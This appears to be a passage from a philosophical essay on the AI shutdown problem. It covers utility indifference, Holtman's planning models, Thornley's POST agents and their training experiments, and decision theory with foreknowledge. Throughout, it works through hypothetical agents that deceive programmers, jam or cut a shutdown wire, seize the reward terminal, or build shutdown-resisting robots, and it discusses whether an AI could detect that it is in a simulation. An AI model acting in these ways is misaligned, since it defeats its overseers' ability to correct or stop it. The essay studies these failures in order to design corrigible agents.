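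A random overwrite could produce any signal, so it is unlikely to produce "ON". Suppose that preparing for "ON" is worth 10 if "ON" arrives and nothing otherwise, and preparing for some other signal is worth 1 if another signal arrives. If an overwritten signal has one chance in a million of reading "ON", the AI compares an expected value of 0.00001 with one of almost exactly 1, and prepares for another signal even though it is practically certain that "ON" will arrive. Once "ON" has arrived, the only remaining world that matters to the AI is one in which thermal motion replaced "ON" with "ON", so it responds as an ordinary agent would. The designers get an agent that acts on the signal after it arrives but doesn't plan for it beforehand, and they don't have to deceive the agent about anything.

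The argument assumes that the AI can compare plans whose expected utilities differ by around one part in 10^30. It also assumes that the AI can't make miracles more likely. If it could do so by heating the wire, it would try to heat the wire whenever C was lower than the utility it expected after a miracle.

### When indifference matches disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke's comparison of two agents betting on a coin is one case of a general theorem, which also covers the theatre ticket and the miracle. Let Z be an unriggable event. One agent, the disbeliever, maximises a reward R and treats Z as impossible. Another, the refunded agent, has accurate beliefs and receives R if Z does not happen and a constant c if it does. The theorem is that the two agents behave identically.

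To see why, let z be the probability of Z, and let A(plan) be the average of R over the cases where Z doesn't happen.

1. The disbeliever removes every case in which Z happens and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Its value for a plan is therefore A(plan).
2. The refunded agent keeps every case, so its value for a plan is z × c + (1 − z) × A(plan).
3. Because Z is unriggable, z is the same for every plan. The refunded agent's value is then just the disbeliever's value, multiplied by one fixed positive number and added to another fixed number.
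4. Neither operation changes the order of the plans, so whichever plan is best for one agent is best for the other.

The wristband robot is an example if its reward counts only the guests whom humans check, so that Z is the event that nobody checks. The robot may know that checks are rare, but it behaves as if humans checked everyone.

Step 3 fails if the agent can influence Z. For example, Z could be a press in the earlier shutdown example. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent does ordinary work (action 1) and 0.1 if it deceives (action 2). Without a press, ordinary work is worth 10 and deception is worth 9.

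| Agent | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbeliever | 10 | 9 | Ordinary work |
| Refunded agent, c = 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | Deception |
| Refunded agent, c = 8 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9 | Ordinary work |
| Agent compensated for a press | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 | Ordinary work |

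The refunded agent with c = 0 doesn't care what happens after a press, since it gets nothing either way. But it cares a lot about whether a press happens, so it deceives its programmers. Setting c at 8 works for these two actions, but Soares and colleagues showed that no single constant works for all actions. The agent in the last row receives Armstrong's compensation, which depends on the action. After a press, it gets what it would have expected without one. It agrees with the disbeliever even though it knows exactly how much influence it has.

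So an agent can have accurate beliefs and still ignore an event that it can influence, but a constant score is not enough to make it do so. Designers can base the score on a stand-in event that the agent can't influence, as in the causal counterfactual, or compensate the agent separately for each plan. With compensation, the agent behaves exactly as the disbeliever does and is just as willing to build Fallenstein's lottery device.

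Z has to be unriggable according to the agent's own model. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of the world, and say that if its estimate differs from that model, designers must apply the methods to the estimate. An agent that wrongly thought it could influence a coin would have the same motive to interfere with the coin as with a button.

### A model for learning and a model for planning

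Holtman separates belief from planning by giving the agent two models. The agent fits its *learning world* to its observations, and this model is supposed to be accurate. The agent's designers specify a *planning world*, which uses what the agent has learned but differs from reality in ways they have chosen. The agent finds the action with the highest expected utility in the planning world, then performs it in the real world.

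One of Holtman's agents has a short time horizon. If its planning world stops after ten steps, the agent has no reason to start a project whose benefits come only on the eleventh. It can still expect the real world to continue, just as a company with a one-year budget can expect to stay open after that year.

Holtman's defence of such models depends on a distinction between theories and specifications. Suppose somebody playing his dice game throws two ones and writes down a total of 12. This observation refutes the model of the game if the model is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses causal models to specify agents, so a planning world can differ from the real world without being false, just as a rule can be broken without being false.

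He defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if its expected utility stays the same however one changes the rule for that variable. This definition also lets one check a design by looking at its diagram. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable to any of the agent's rewards, the agent is indifferent to that variable, because calculating a reward requires only the rules for the variables upstream of it.

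The input terminal from which an agent reads its reward function shows how designers can use this. In an accurate model, there is a chain

action → future terminal → future reward function → future reward

and the agent has a motive to seize the terminal. For the planning world, the designers can redraw the diagram so that the reward function on the terminal *now* determines all future rewards. The agent's actions may still change the future terminal, but nothing leads from there to a reward. When humans do enter a new function, the agent builds its next planning world around that one.

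The absence of a chain guarantees indifference, but an agent can also be indifferent when there is one, as was the agent that got exactly the same utility from shutdown as from its best ordinary action. Designers also have to look for every chain. If the terminal contains metal that the agent could turn into paperclips, a chain runs from the terminal's physical state to the reward, and the agent may dismantle the terminal for parts even though it doesn't want to control what the terminal displays.

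### Agents with no preference about when shutdown comes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed another way for an agent to ignore its influence, this time through its preferences. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and measures its length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal. His agents have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent may prefer making six paperclips before shutdown on Tuesday to making five before shutdown on Tuesday. But it has no preference between either of these and making any number of paperclips before shutdown on Wednesday.

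Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. This raises the worry that a POST-agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never completely rules out any length. Resisting might give it a 1% chance of shutdown on Tuesday and a 99% chance of shutdown on Wednesday, and allowing shutdown might reverse these odds. Both options then include the same two lengths, so the agent can have a preference between them.

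Thornley's proof that the agent will prefer to allow shutdown has three main steps. He first extends POST from trajectories to gambles, using three further conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences. The agent then has preferences only between gambles that give some probability to the same set of lengths. Next, he assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give up anything to make one of them more likely. If you don't mind which flavour of ice cream you win on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the person who spins it. It follows that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between lengths, which he calls Neutrality. Finally, he assumes that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up something, if only time and energy that could have gone into paperclips.

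For example, suppose an agent that allows shutdown will make 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. If it resists, it will make one fewer in either case, so 0 or 2, but the probability of a late shutdown rises from 0.1 to 0.9. An ordinary paperclip maximiser expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. A POST-agent prefers 1 to 0 given an early shutdown, and 3 to 2 given a late one, so it allows shutdown. It can know all these probabilities.

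Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one plan is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. For example, one plan might earn a user $1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing immediately and $3 later. Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, to handle these cases. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when choosing among gambles of the same length, that its preferences are transitive, and that designers have trained it to treat a dollar in a short trajectory as balancing a dollar in a long one. He also assumes that swapping part of a gamble for something the agent likes equally well makes no difference to the agent.

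The first plan earns $1 whether shutdown is early or late. The second earns $0 if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late. The agent likes the second plan as much as getting $1.50 in both cases, because the only difference is that $1.50 moves from one length to the other. By Neutrality, $1.50 in both cases is better than $1 in both cases, so the agent prefers the second plan. In general, the agent adds up a plan's expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely the plan makes each length. It can therefore make long-term investments, and it behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

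The agent's certainty is only a way of describing its behaviour. Thornley stresses that the agent can have accurate beliefs about its influence, which he considers an advantage over proposals that give an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible. The agent also needn't act as if shutdown will never come. For example, if designers make a dollar in long trajectories count for half as much, the agent will act as if long trajectories were half as likely.

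Neutrality+ has the same form as the fixed-probability counterfactual, since it fixes the weights on different lengths and lets the plan affect the averages within each. It also has the same weakness, as Thornley acknowledges. In one of his cases, the agent has already earned $2, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn another $3. Shutdown comes late after a bad toss, but after a good one there is an 80% chance that it comes early, before the agent can earn the $3. The agent could build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after a good toss and cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 20%. Building the robot raises the average earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the average given an early one at $2, so the agent builds it.

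Thornley thinks this will rarely matter, because building the robot costs something. On his figures, any cost above about 42 cents would deter the agent. He also argues that the agent would choose the cheapest way of building it, which would usually be easy for humans to notice. Both claims depend on how much such devices cost, and they may not hold for an agent that can write a program to do the job in a second.

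### Objections and experiments

POST-agents can be reckless. Suppose working honestly earns $1 and leads to early shutdown 1% of the time, while stealing earns $2 and leads to early shutdown 99% of the time. If shutdown comes late, the agent earns another $100 whether or not it stole. A POST-agent steals, because stealing earns more if shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) and if it comes late ($102 rather than $101). On average, it earns about $3 instead of $100. Thornley answers that humans can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to dislike stealing.

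Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning with a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for tax evasion or you won't, and in both cases you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad says that a POST-agent similarly fails to consider that it could extend its own life.

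Thornley had already discussed a similar example, in which somebody offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake only because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than refuse and lose it. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so it isn't making the tax evader's mistake. This seems right as a defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's other complaint, which is about performance. He describes a grid on which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained to be neutral will choose randomly between the two lengths, however many coins the longer game offers. Even if the agent's beliefs are perfectly accurate, its users miss out on coins when it chooses the shorter game. Thorstad doubts that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown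 is strong enough to justify this loss.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in this way in gridworlds. Their method reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing lengths at random. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is how evenly it spreads its choices across the lengths, and on usefulness, which is how many coins it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in the same number of steps. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful, which Thornley and colleagues describe as initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents.

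In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to language models. According to their online summary, the training carried over to situations that the agents had not met. The reinforcement-learning agents were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with ordinary training, depending on the algorithm. In an update of 7 October 2026, they explained that their earlier results for language models were partly due to the order of the options. They had therefore repeated the experiments with bigger models, put the options in random order, and let the models reason before answering.

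The gains in usefulness don't contradict Thorstad, because the score compares an agent only with what was possible in a game of the same length. An agent that ends the game after two steps can get a perfect score while leaving most of the coins on the grid. The scores also don't show what an agent believes, because both depend entirely on its choices. An agent that had never noticed its influence on shutdown could score as well as one that had.

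### Whether it matters if we call it belief or value

The difference between a disbeliever and an agent with accurate beliefs is more than verbal, even though they make the same choices as long as the agent thinks that Z might not happen. Until then, no bet on an unriggable event will distinguish them. But if Z happens, the disbeliever has observed something to which it gave a probability of zero, and the usual rule for updating beliefs would require dividing by zero. The refunded agent merely becomes indifferent, since it will receive c whatever it does. Similarly, when a theatre cancels a play, someone with a refundable ticket can go home, but someone who was certain that the play couldn't be cancelled has to make sense of an event they had ruled out.

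A false belief can also force changes to an agent's other beliefs. Thornley imagines an agent that is certain shutdown is impossible, but whose beliefs about physics imply that it is possible. To be consistent, the agent would have to give up some of its beliefs about physics, and it is hard to predict what else would change as a result. An agent that gives no weight to its influence on shutdown can keep its beliefs about physics. Giving no weight to that influence is a preference, so learning more about the button cannot show that it was mistaken.

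Holtman's agent is harder to classify. If an agent's beliefs are whatever it uses to predict its observations, this agent's beliefs are in the learning world, and none of them are false. If its beliefs are whatever guides its actions, they are in the planning world, and many of them are false. People who define belief through betting would have to accept the second account. But the learning world is the better candidate for what the agent believes, because it includes the agent's influence on the terminal and is the model that the agent corrects when its predictions fail. The agent is roughly like a judge who disregards inadmissible evidence but still knows what the evidence was.

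Putting the oddity in the agent's values has drawbacks. An ordinary utility function assigns each outcome a number that doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought the outcome was, whereas Armstrong's correction does depend on this. The 96 that it adds to a world with an explosion is the difference between two averages over other worlds, so if the AI changed its mind about how likely those were, it would value this one differently. POST-agents avoid such corrections, but they cannot rank all their possible lives on a single scale. Other agents could try to exploit this through a series of trades that leaves a POST-agent worse off. Thornley proposes training the agent to make a plan and stick to it, which some philosophers consider irrational. He replies that an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

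## Whether one can be certain of an outcome and still deliberate about it

An agent that is compensated for a button press, as Armstrong proposes, or that has Thornley's preferences can know the truth about its influence over the press. An agent could instead be certain that the press will happen. That certainty doesn't imply that the agent has nothing left to decide about the button, as an everyday case shows.

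A commuter is sure that she will catch her train, because she is going to run for it. If she walked, she would miss it. Say that she is 99% likely to run, that running gives her a 98% chance of catching the train, and that walking gives her a 5% chance. Then

P(catch) = 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.97

P(catch | do(run)) − P(catch | do(walk)) = 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93

The first number is her confidence in the outcome, and the second is her influence over it. Her confidence is the average probability of the outcome across the actions she might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each one, so it is high whenever she is likely to do what works. The calculation of her influence doesn't use these weights.

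She could even be completely certain that she will run and that running will work, so that P(catch) is 1. The ordinary conditional probability P(catch | walk) is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability that she walks, which is zero. But P(catch | do(walk)) still has a value and gives her a reason to run, because it comes from her understanding of trains and distances and doesn't depend on how likely she is to walk.

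### The idle argument

Fatalists deny that we have any reason to take precautions. Their best-known argument, the idle argument, was popular in London during the wartime bombing, according to Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964). When the siren sounds and you set off for the shelter, the fatalist says that either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, your precautions won't work, and if it isn't, you don't need them, so there is no point in going.

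According to Dummett, the fatalist's mistake is to claim that precautions are unnecessary. He grants that in a weak sense of "if", "you will survive" implies "if you don't take shelter, you will survive". But in this sense, "if you don't take shelter, you will die" can be true as well. Both are true of anyone who does take shelter, because a weak "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. Dummett counts a precaution as effective if you survive when you take it and die when you don't. The fatalist has shown only that the first "if" sentence is true, which doesn't rule out the second, so the precaution may still be what saves you.

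Dummett preferred not to rely on a stronger sense of "if", because it is notoriously hard to define. Causal models now offer one. In these models, the fatalist infers P(survive | do(stay in bed)) = 1 from P(survive) = 1, and the commuter's case shows that this inference is invalid.

### Three beliefs that do not fit together

Dummett asked whether the same reply would defend someone who tries to affect the past. He imagines a tribe whose young men prove their courage on a six-day trip, with two days of travel, two of hunting lions, and two of returning home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although by the fifth day they have already been brave or cowardly. The objection that his last two days of dancing are therefore either unnecessary or useless repeats the idle argument, and the chief can answer it as Dummett answered the fatalist.

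A better challenge is to ask him to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report was true, his dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he inexplicably can't move his legs, the men's bravery seems to make the dancing possible, rather than the reverse. But he might dance and then learn that somebody had bribed the observers to lie. If this kept happening, he could go on believing that his dancing promotes bravery and that he can dance whenever he chooses, but he would have to stop believing that he could find out how the men had behaved independently of whether he intended to dance.

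Dummett concludes that nobody can comfortably hold all three of these beliefs about an action and an event:

1. The action makes the event more likely.
2. I can perform the action or not, as I choose.
3. I can know whether the event happens independently of whether I intend to perform the action.

We usually accept the third belief for past events, and so we deny that we can affect them. We give it up for many future events. The commuter's confidence about the train depends on her intention to run, and she would lose that confidence if she changed her mind. Dummett calls this "knowledge in intention" and contrasts it with prediction from causal laws. If she had heard that the train was running an hour late, she could have predicted that she would catch it whether she ran or walked, and would have had no reason to run.

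An agent may claim to know that a button will be pressed whatever it intends. If it also believes that cutting a wire would prevent the press and that it can cut the wire whenever it likes, it has to give up one of these beliefs. Either cutting the wire wouldn't prevent the press, or the agent can't cut it, or its knowledge of the press depends on its intention to leave the wire alone. In the last case, the agent can still influence whether the button is pressed.

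Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees with Dummett that affecting the past is no more problematic in principle than affecting the future, but denies that we have to limit what an agent knows to make sense of it. Dummett accepted that real foreknowledge might change matters.

### Whether the commuter can predict that she will run

The train calculation assigned a probability of 0.99 to the commuter's own act. Some philosophers think she can't assign her act a probability while she is making up her mind. The main defenders of this view are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, and its slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. In the weak version, people who are choosing cannot give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, they cannot give their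 options probabilities at all.

The strong version also affects what they can believe about outcomes. If the commuter knows her chances of catching the train when she runs and when she walks, then her confidence that she will catch it reveals how likely she thinks she is to run:

P(run) = (0.97 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) ≈ 0.99

So if she can't have a probability for running, she can't have one for catching the train either. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's current options.

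Spohn's simplest argument is that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own possible actions are useless for deciding between them. A commuter deciding whether to run for a train needs to know how likely she is to catch it if she runs and if she walks. How likely she is to run doesn't enter into the expected utility of either option.

He also argues from betting. Suppose that a person's probability for an event is the ratio of price to prize at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Someone who regards $90 as a fair price for a bet that pays $200 has a probability of 0.45. Suppose also that the commuter would rather walk, and would run only if it earned her at least $4. She should accept a bet on her own running that costs $10 and pays $15, because she can buy it, run, and gain $5. She should refuse one that costs $4 and pays $6, because she would gain only $2,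 even though the ratio is the same. Her decision depends on the size of the gain and not on the ratio, so no ratio measures her confidence that she will run.

Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is sure she will run once she has bought the bet. Buying a bet on an act is different from deciding to perform it, and if she doubted that she would follow through, she might well refuse the first bet too. To be sure she will follow through, she has to be sure she will act rationally. But then she is certain which act she will choose, and even the weak thesis rules that out.

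Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, offers a different argument. Suppose the commuter prefers running, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she runs. She can choose to buy the bet and run as a single option, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. Her betting rate is therefore 1. If this is also her probability, she is certain that she will run. According to the weak thesis, walking is then no longer open to her. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so the only options open to anyone would be the rational ones, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this by denying that people assign probabilities to their own options while they are choosing. He argues that such probabilities would make the theory of choice empty unless they played no part in the choice, in which case they would be useless. He doesn't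 claim that having them is incoherent in itself.

Rabinowicz objects that the argument conflates being willing to both bet and run with being willing to bet, considered on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt that he will change lanes. Levi replies that if the commuter considers the bet on its own, she is treating her running as outside her control, and so she isn't deliberating about it.

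Rabinowicz also raises a puzzle about memory. Yesterday the commuter had good evidence that she would run today, and she gave it a high probability. She still has the evidence and remembers her reasoning. It is strange to say that she must discard the estimate just because the time has come to choose. He suggests that a defender of the thesis might divide the mind into a part that predicts and a part that chooses, with some of the first part's results hidden from the second. (Holtman's agent has a similar division.)

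In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the arguments from betting and from emptiness, along with others that appeal to agency and decision theory, and proposes several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own acts. Some causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it would cause, add that beliefs about what one will do are part of being a free agent, though their theory never requires people to predict their acts.

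*Decision and foreknowledge*, by Gallow, discusses a well-known problem that suggests one possible use for confidence about your own act. You must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are very reliable. The more confident you are that you will go to Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. Your confidence therefore affects what each option seems to be worth. Levi would not accept this as a counterexample. He says Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle about a predictor of this kind, isn't a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction.

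Much of this dispute is about what a probability is. If it has to be a betting rate that guides the choice in question, Spohn and Levi have a good case that the act being chosen has none. If it is a degree of confidence, the commuter seems to have one, and she can still compare running with walking. Even someone who accepts the strong thesis can allow an agent to deliberate with a planning model in which a button press is fixed. In that model, the formula that recovered P(run) would divide by zero, so the agent learns nothing about its own act from the probability of the press.

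### When somebody tells you the outcome in advance

The commuter's certainty came from her own plans. Gallow considers certainty that comes from the future event itself, as it would if a time traveller or an oracle had seen the event and reported it. He argues, against many philosophers, that decisions made with such foreknowledge cause no new trouble for causal decision theory, provided that one distinguishes knowing that something will happen from knowing that it will happen no matter what one does.

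Sometimes you know both what the outcome will be and that your choice does not affect it. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, so it is ordinarily worth $25 on average. If you know from an oracle that the coin will land tails, you should compare betting and not betting with tails held fixed, because betting has no effect on the coin. You should therefore keep your $50.

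In a second, harder case, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life's savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He doesn't know that he would survive without armour, though he might conclude from the prediction that he doesn't need it. Gallow gives survival a value of 10 and the savings a value of 1, which gives the following comparison.

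| What the pauper actually does | Value of what he did, given that he survives | Expected value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the armour | 10 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |
| Keeps his savings | 11 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

A man who is sure he will survive can still see that his choice about whether to buy armour matters. If he buys it, it very probably saves his life. If he doesn't, he survives without it, and buying it would only have cost him money and exposed him to a 10% risk of death. Causal decision theory recommends buying the armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and otherwise recommends not buying it. Gallow thinks it is a flaw for the advice to depend on the man's prediction of his own choice, but the problem about Death has the same feature without any foreknowledge.

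The philosopher Reuben Stern has proposed a rule for such cases that closely resembles the designs for AI agents. Under this rule, you work out what each of your options would lead to while holding the foreknown fact fixed. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle reports that a future medical test will find your lungs black. Stern advises smoking, because if your lungs are treated as black whatever you do, smoking and not smoking carry the same risk of cancer, and smoking is more enjoyable.

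Gallow objects that you don't know your lungs will blacken whether or not you smoke. He adds the assumption that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If you then smoke, your choice has probably killed you. If you don't, you should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that you misunderstood her. He compares the smoker to someone who stays in bed because they know they will miss an important meeting, when they know this only because they know they will stay in bed.

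The problem is clearer in his last example, where you can take either $1 or $100 and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Holding this fixed means assuming you will be $100 richer even if you take the $1, so Stern's rule ranks the two options equally.

This is an excellent reason to reject Stern's rule as advice for somebody who wants $100. But in the button case, the rule does exactly what designers want, because the same calculation makes jamming pointless. The rule is bad advice because it leaves out an effect that the person cares about, whereas the designers leave out that effect on purpose.

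### Facts that an act leaves unaffected

Someone choosing for their own benefit needs a better account of what to hold fixed. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes holding fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect. On his view, an option is as good as the outcomes one should expect in possible worlds where one takes it and those facts still hold. He adds that one should assume, when evaluating each option, that it is compatible with those facts.

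He needs this addition because of an example by Arif Ahmed. In it, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or not, and each option is a bet on whether the past and the laws determine that you don't raise it.

| | They determine that you don't raise your arm | They don't determine this |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
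| Don't raise it | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past, so a standard causal decision theorist holds it fixed when comparing your options, and raising your arm is $9 better under either possible past. But if you raise it, the past can't have determined that you wouldn't, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you leave it down. Kment's theory recommends leaving your arm down, because it considers raising your arm only together with a past that would allow it. His theory agrees with evidential decision theory when facts that your act doesn't affect determine what you do, and with causal decision theory when they don't. If you are unsure whether they do, it averages the two assessments.

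McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, draws a different conclusion from a similar bet, which you win only if the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept it. You should obviously accept. McNamara still holds that an act's effects are what matter, but argues that the usual formulation of causal decision theory is flawed because it doesn't account for how the meaning of "if I were to do this" varies with context.

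Kment and McNamara disagree about the repair, but their examples show that it can be a mistake to hold fixed even a fact one can't influence, if that fact determines what one will do. By Kment's standard, an agent should not hold fixed a press that they can prevent, but should hold fixed the hidden die in Taylor's design, because they can't influence it and it doesn't determine what they do.

An agent may also have influence over an event while its best act leaves the event alone. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that evidential decision theory can't represent such cases, because in that theory an act that doesn't influence the desired outcome is never the best one. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovery if a doctor does nothing, 60% with one drug and 50% with another. The doctor is 80% likely to do nothing and 10% likely to prescribe each drug. The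 overall chance of recovery is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83

If influence means changing this overall probability, then doing nothing counts as a helpful intervention, because it raises the chance of recovery from 0.83 to 0.9. Whenever the overall probability is an average over the doctor's own options, the best option must be above it unless all the options are equal. A causal model can instead compare each drug with what would happen if nobody intervened. Doing nothing then has no effect on the patient, but it is still the best choice.

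### Supposing an event and believing it

A model with do(button down) is coherent if one treats the intervention as a supposition. The agent can suppose that the button is down in one line of a calculation and up in the next, as it does under the causal counterfactual, and combine the results, though it couldn't believe both. Like Holtman's planning world, a supposition isn't a claim about the real button, so the agent can drop it after the calculation without changing its beliefs.

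Belief brings in evidence. In the earlier example of an agent that can report or hide its errors, the button goes down with probability 0.58 if it reports them and 0.18 if it hides them. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to do either. If it comes to believe, in the ordinary way, that the button will go down, it should also become more confident that it will report its errors:

0.5 × 0.58 / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.18) ≈ 0.76

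Under do(button down), the probability stays at 0.5. The belief therefore gives the agent a prediction of its own act, which the supposition does not. Levi thinks a deliberating agent can't use such a prediction. The belief also doesn't change the agent's influence. Like the pauper, the agent can be sure of the outcome and still see that the outcome depends on what it does.

To remove the influence as well, the agent would have to believe that the button will go down *whatever it does*. If the agent can jam the button, this is a false belief of the kind that Thornley warned about, and Dummett's argument shows that the agent must also deny either that jamming works or that it can jam the button. If an engineer asked this agent whether cutting a wire would disable the button, it might answer wrongly. An agent that only supposes that the button will go down can answer correctly, because it doesn't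 have to change its beliefs about the wiring to fit the supposition.

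## The view that a superintelligent agent cannot be kept ignorant of its influence

An engineer might knowingly give the agent a false belief about the wiring, since an agent that thinks it can't affect the button has no reason to try. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a belief wouldn't last in a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human. Soares also led the work on corrigibility that showed when an agent will manipulate its shutdown button.

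### Teaching an AI that the world is flat

Suppose developers want an AI to believe that the world is flat. They could train it on texts in which only flat-earthers discuss the shape of the Earth, and a fairly weak AI might well believe them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the belief to disappear as the AI gets better at prediction. Developers could keep it away from cameras on rockets, but it could still work out the truth from how distant ships look on the horizon, from the orbits of the planets, or from the lengths of shadows, which Eratosthenes used to calculate the Earth's circumference thousands of years ago. An AI that knew nothing of shadows or trigonometry would be useless for most purposes.

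This argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the world is so complicated that a good predictor needs general machinery for noticing anomalies, forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them. If an AI instead kept its beliefs in a giant table, developers could change one entry and leave the rest alone. A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it. The discrepancies in flat-earth theory are much larger than the one in Mercury's orbit that helped Einstein to see that Newton's physics was wrong. Even if surgeons altered her neurons so that she could never conclude that the Earth is round, she might notice that her observations were inconsistent and that something was stopping her from seeing why. If she was good at building minds, she could build one without the obstruction and ask it.

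Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a far-future civilization with a deep understanding of minds could build an excellent predictor with this one false belief, but they say nobody is likely to manage it with anything like today's tools. So their objection is about engineering, and an agent with a false belief about its influence could still be coherent. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent that has accurate beliefs and ignores its influence only in its planning model, as Holtman's does.

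### Inferring influence without testing it

An agent can work out that it influences a stop button without ever touching the button. Suppose it believes that people press stop buttons when they see a machine making errors, and that people will see its errors only if it reports them. Together, these claims imply that reporting its errors makes a press more likely. If the agent is 99% confident of each claim, it has to be at least 98% confident of the conclusion, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one of the claims is false.

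The same arithmetic shows how much an agent would have to change its other beliefs to hold the false one. It can give the conclusion a probability of zero only if its doubts about the two claims add up to at least 100%, for example if it is 50% unsure of each. Thornley worried that certainty about shutdown would force a similar change in an agent's beliefs about physics. An agent that is only 50% confident that people stop faulty machines will be bad at many jobs that have nothing to do with its own button.

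If the argument were longer, the agent could doubt each premise less. With a hundred premises, a 1% doubt about each would be enough. But the arguments for influence over a button are short, and there are several. The agent might also reason that a cut wire carries no signal and that it can cut this wire, or that people can be persuaded and that it is good at persuading them. It would need separate doubts to block each argument. Alternatively, it could believe all the premises and never put them together. Many humans do this on some subjects, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a highly capable agent to overcome this failure.

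Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about an AI's beliefs about its own situation in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the same resources. Some AI researchers have suggested moving an AI through a series of ever larger simulations, so that after its release it would suspect the real world was another simulation and hesitate to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would know the difference, because the real world is big enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist. They also argue that if a superintelligent AI made a stock trade, traders might make a billion more trades in response over the next day, and the AI's operators couldn't plausibly fake that pattern of intelligent reactions.

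An AI's influence is also a fact about its own situation, and the AI gets new evidence of that influence whenever somebody reacts to what it does. This makes its influence harder to hide than the shape of the Earth, which most people never have reason to check.

### A probability of exactly zero

A defender of the false belief can reply that evidence changes an agent's mind only if the agent gave the alternative some chance to begin with. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

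new odds of influence = old odds × P(observation | influence) / P(observation | no influence)

Each new observation multiplies the agent's odds by some number, so if the odds start at zero, they stay at zero whatever the agent observes. The agent needn't ignore any evidence or miscalculate for this to happen.

The agent must give its influence a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a second agent starts with a probability of one in a million, then makes a series of observations that are each twice as likely if it has influence.

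| Observations | Agent that starts at one in a million | Agent that starts at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 51% | 0 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0 |

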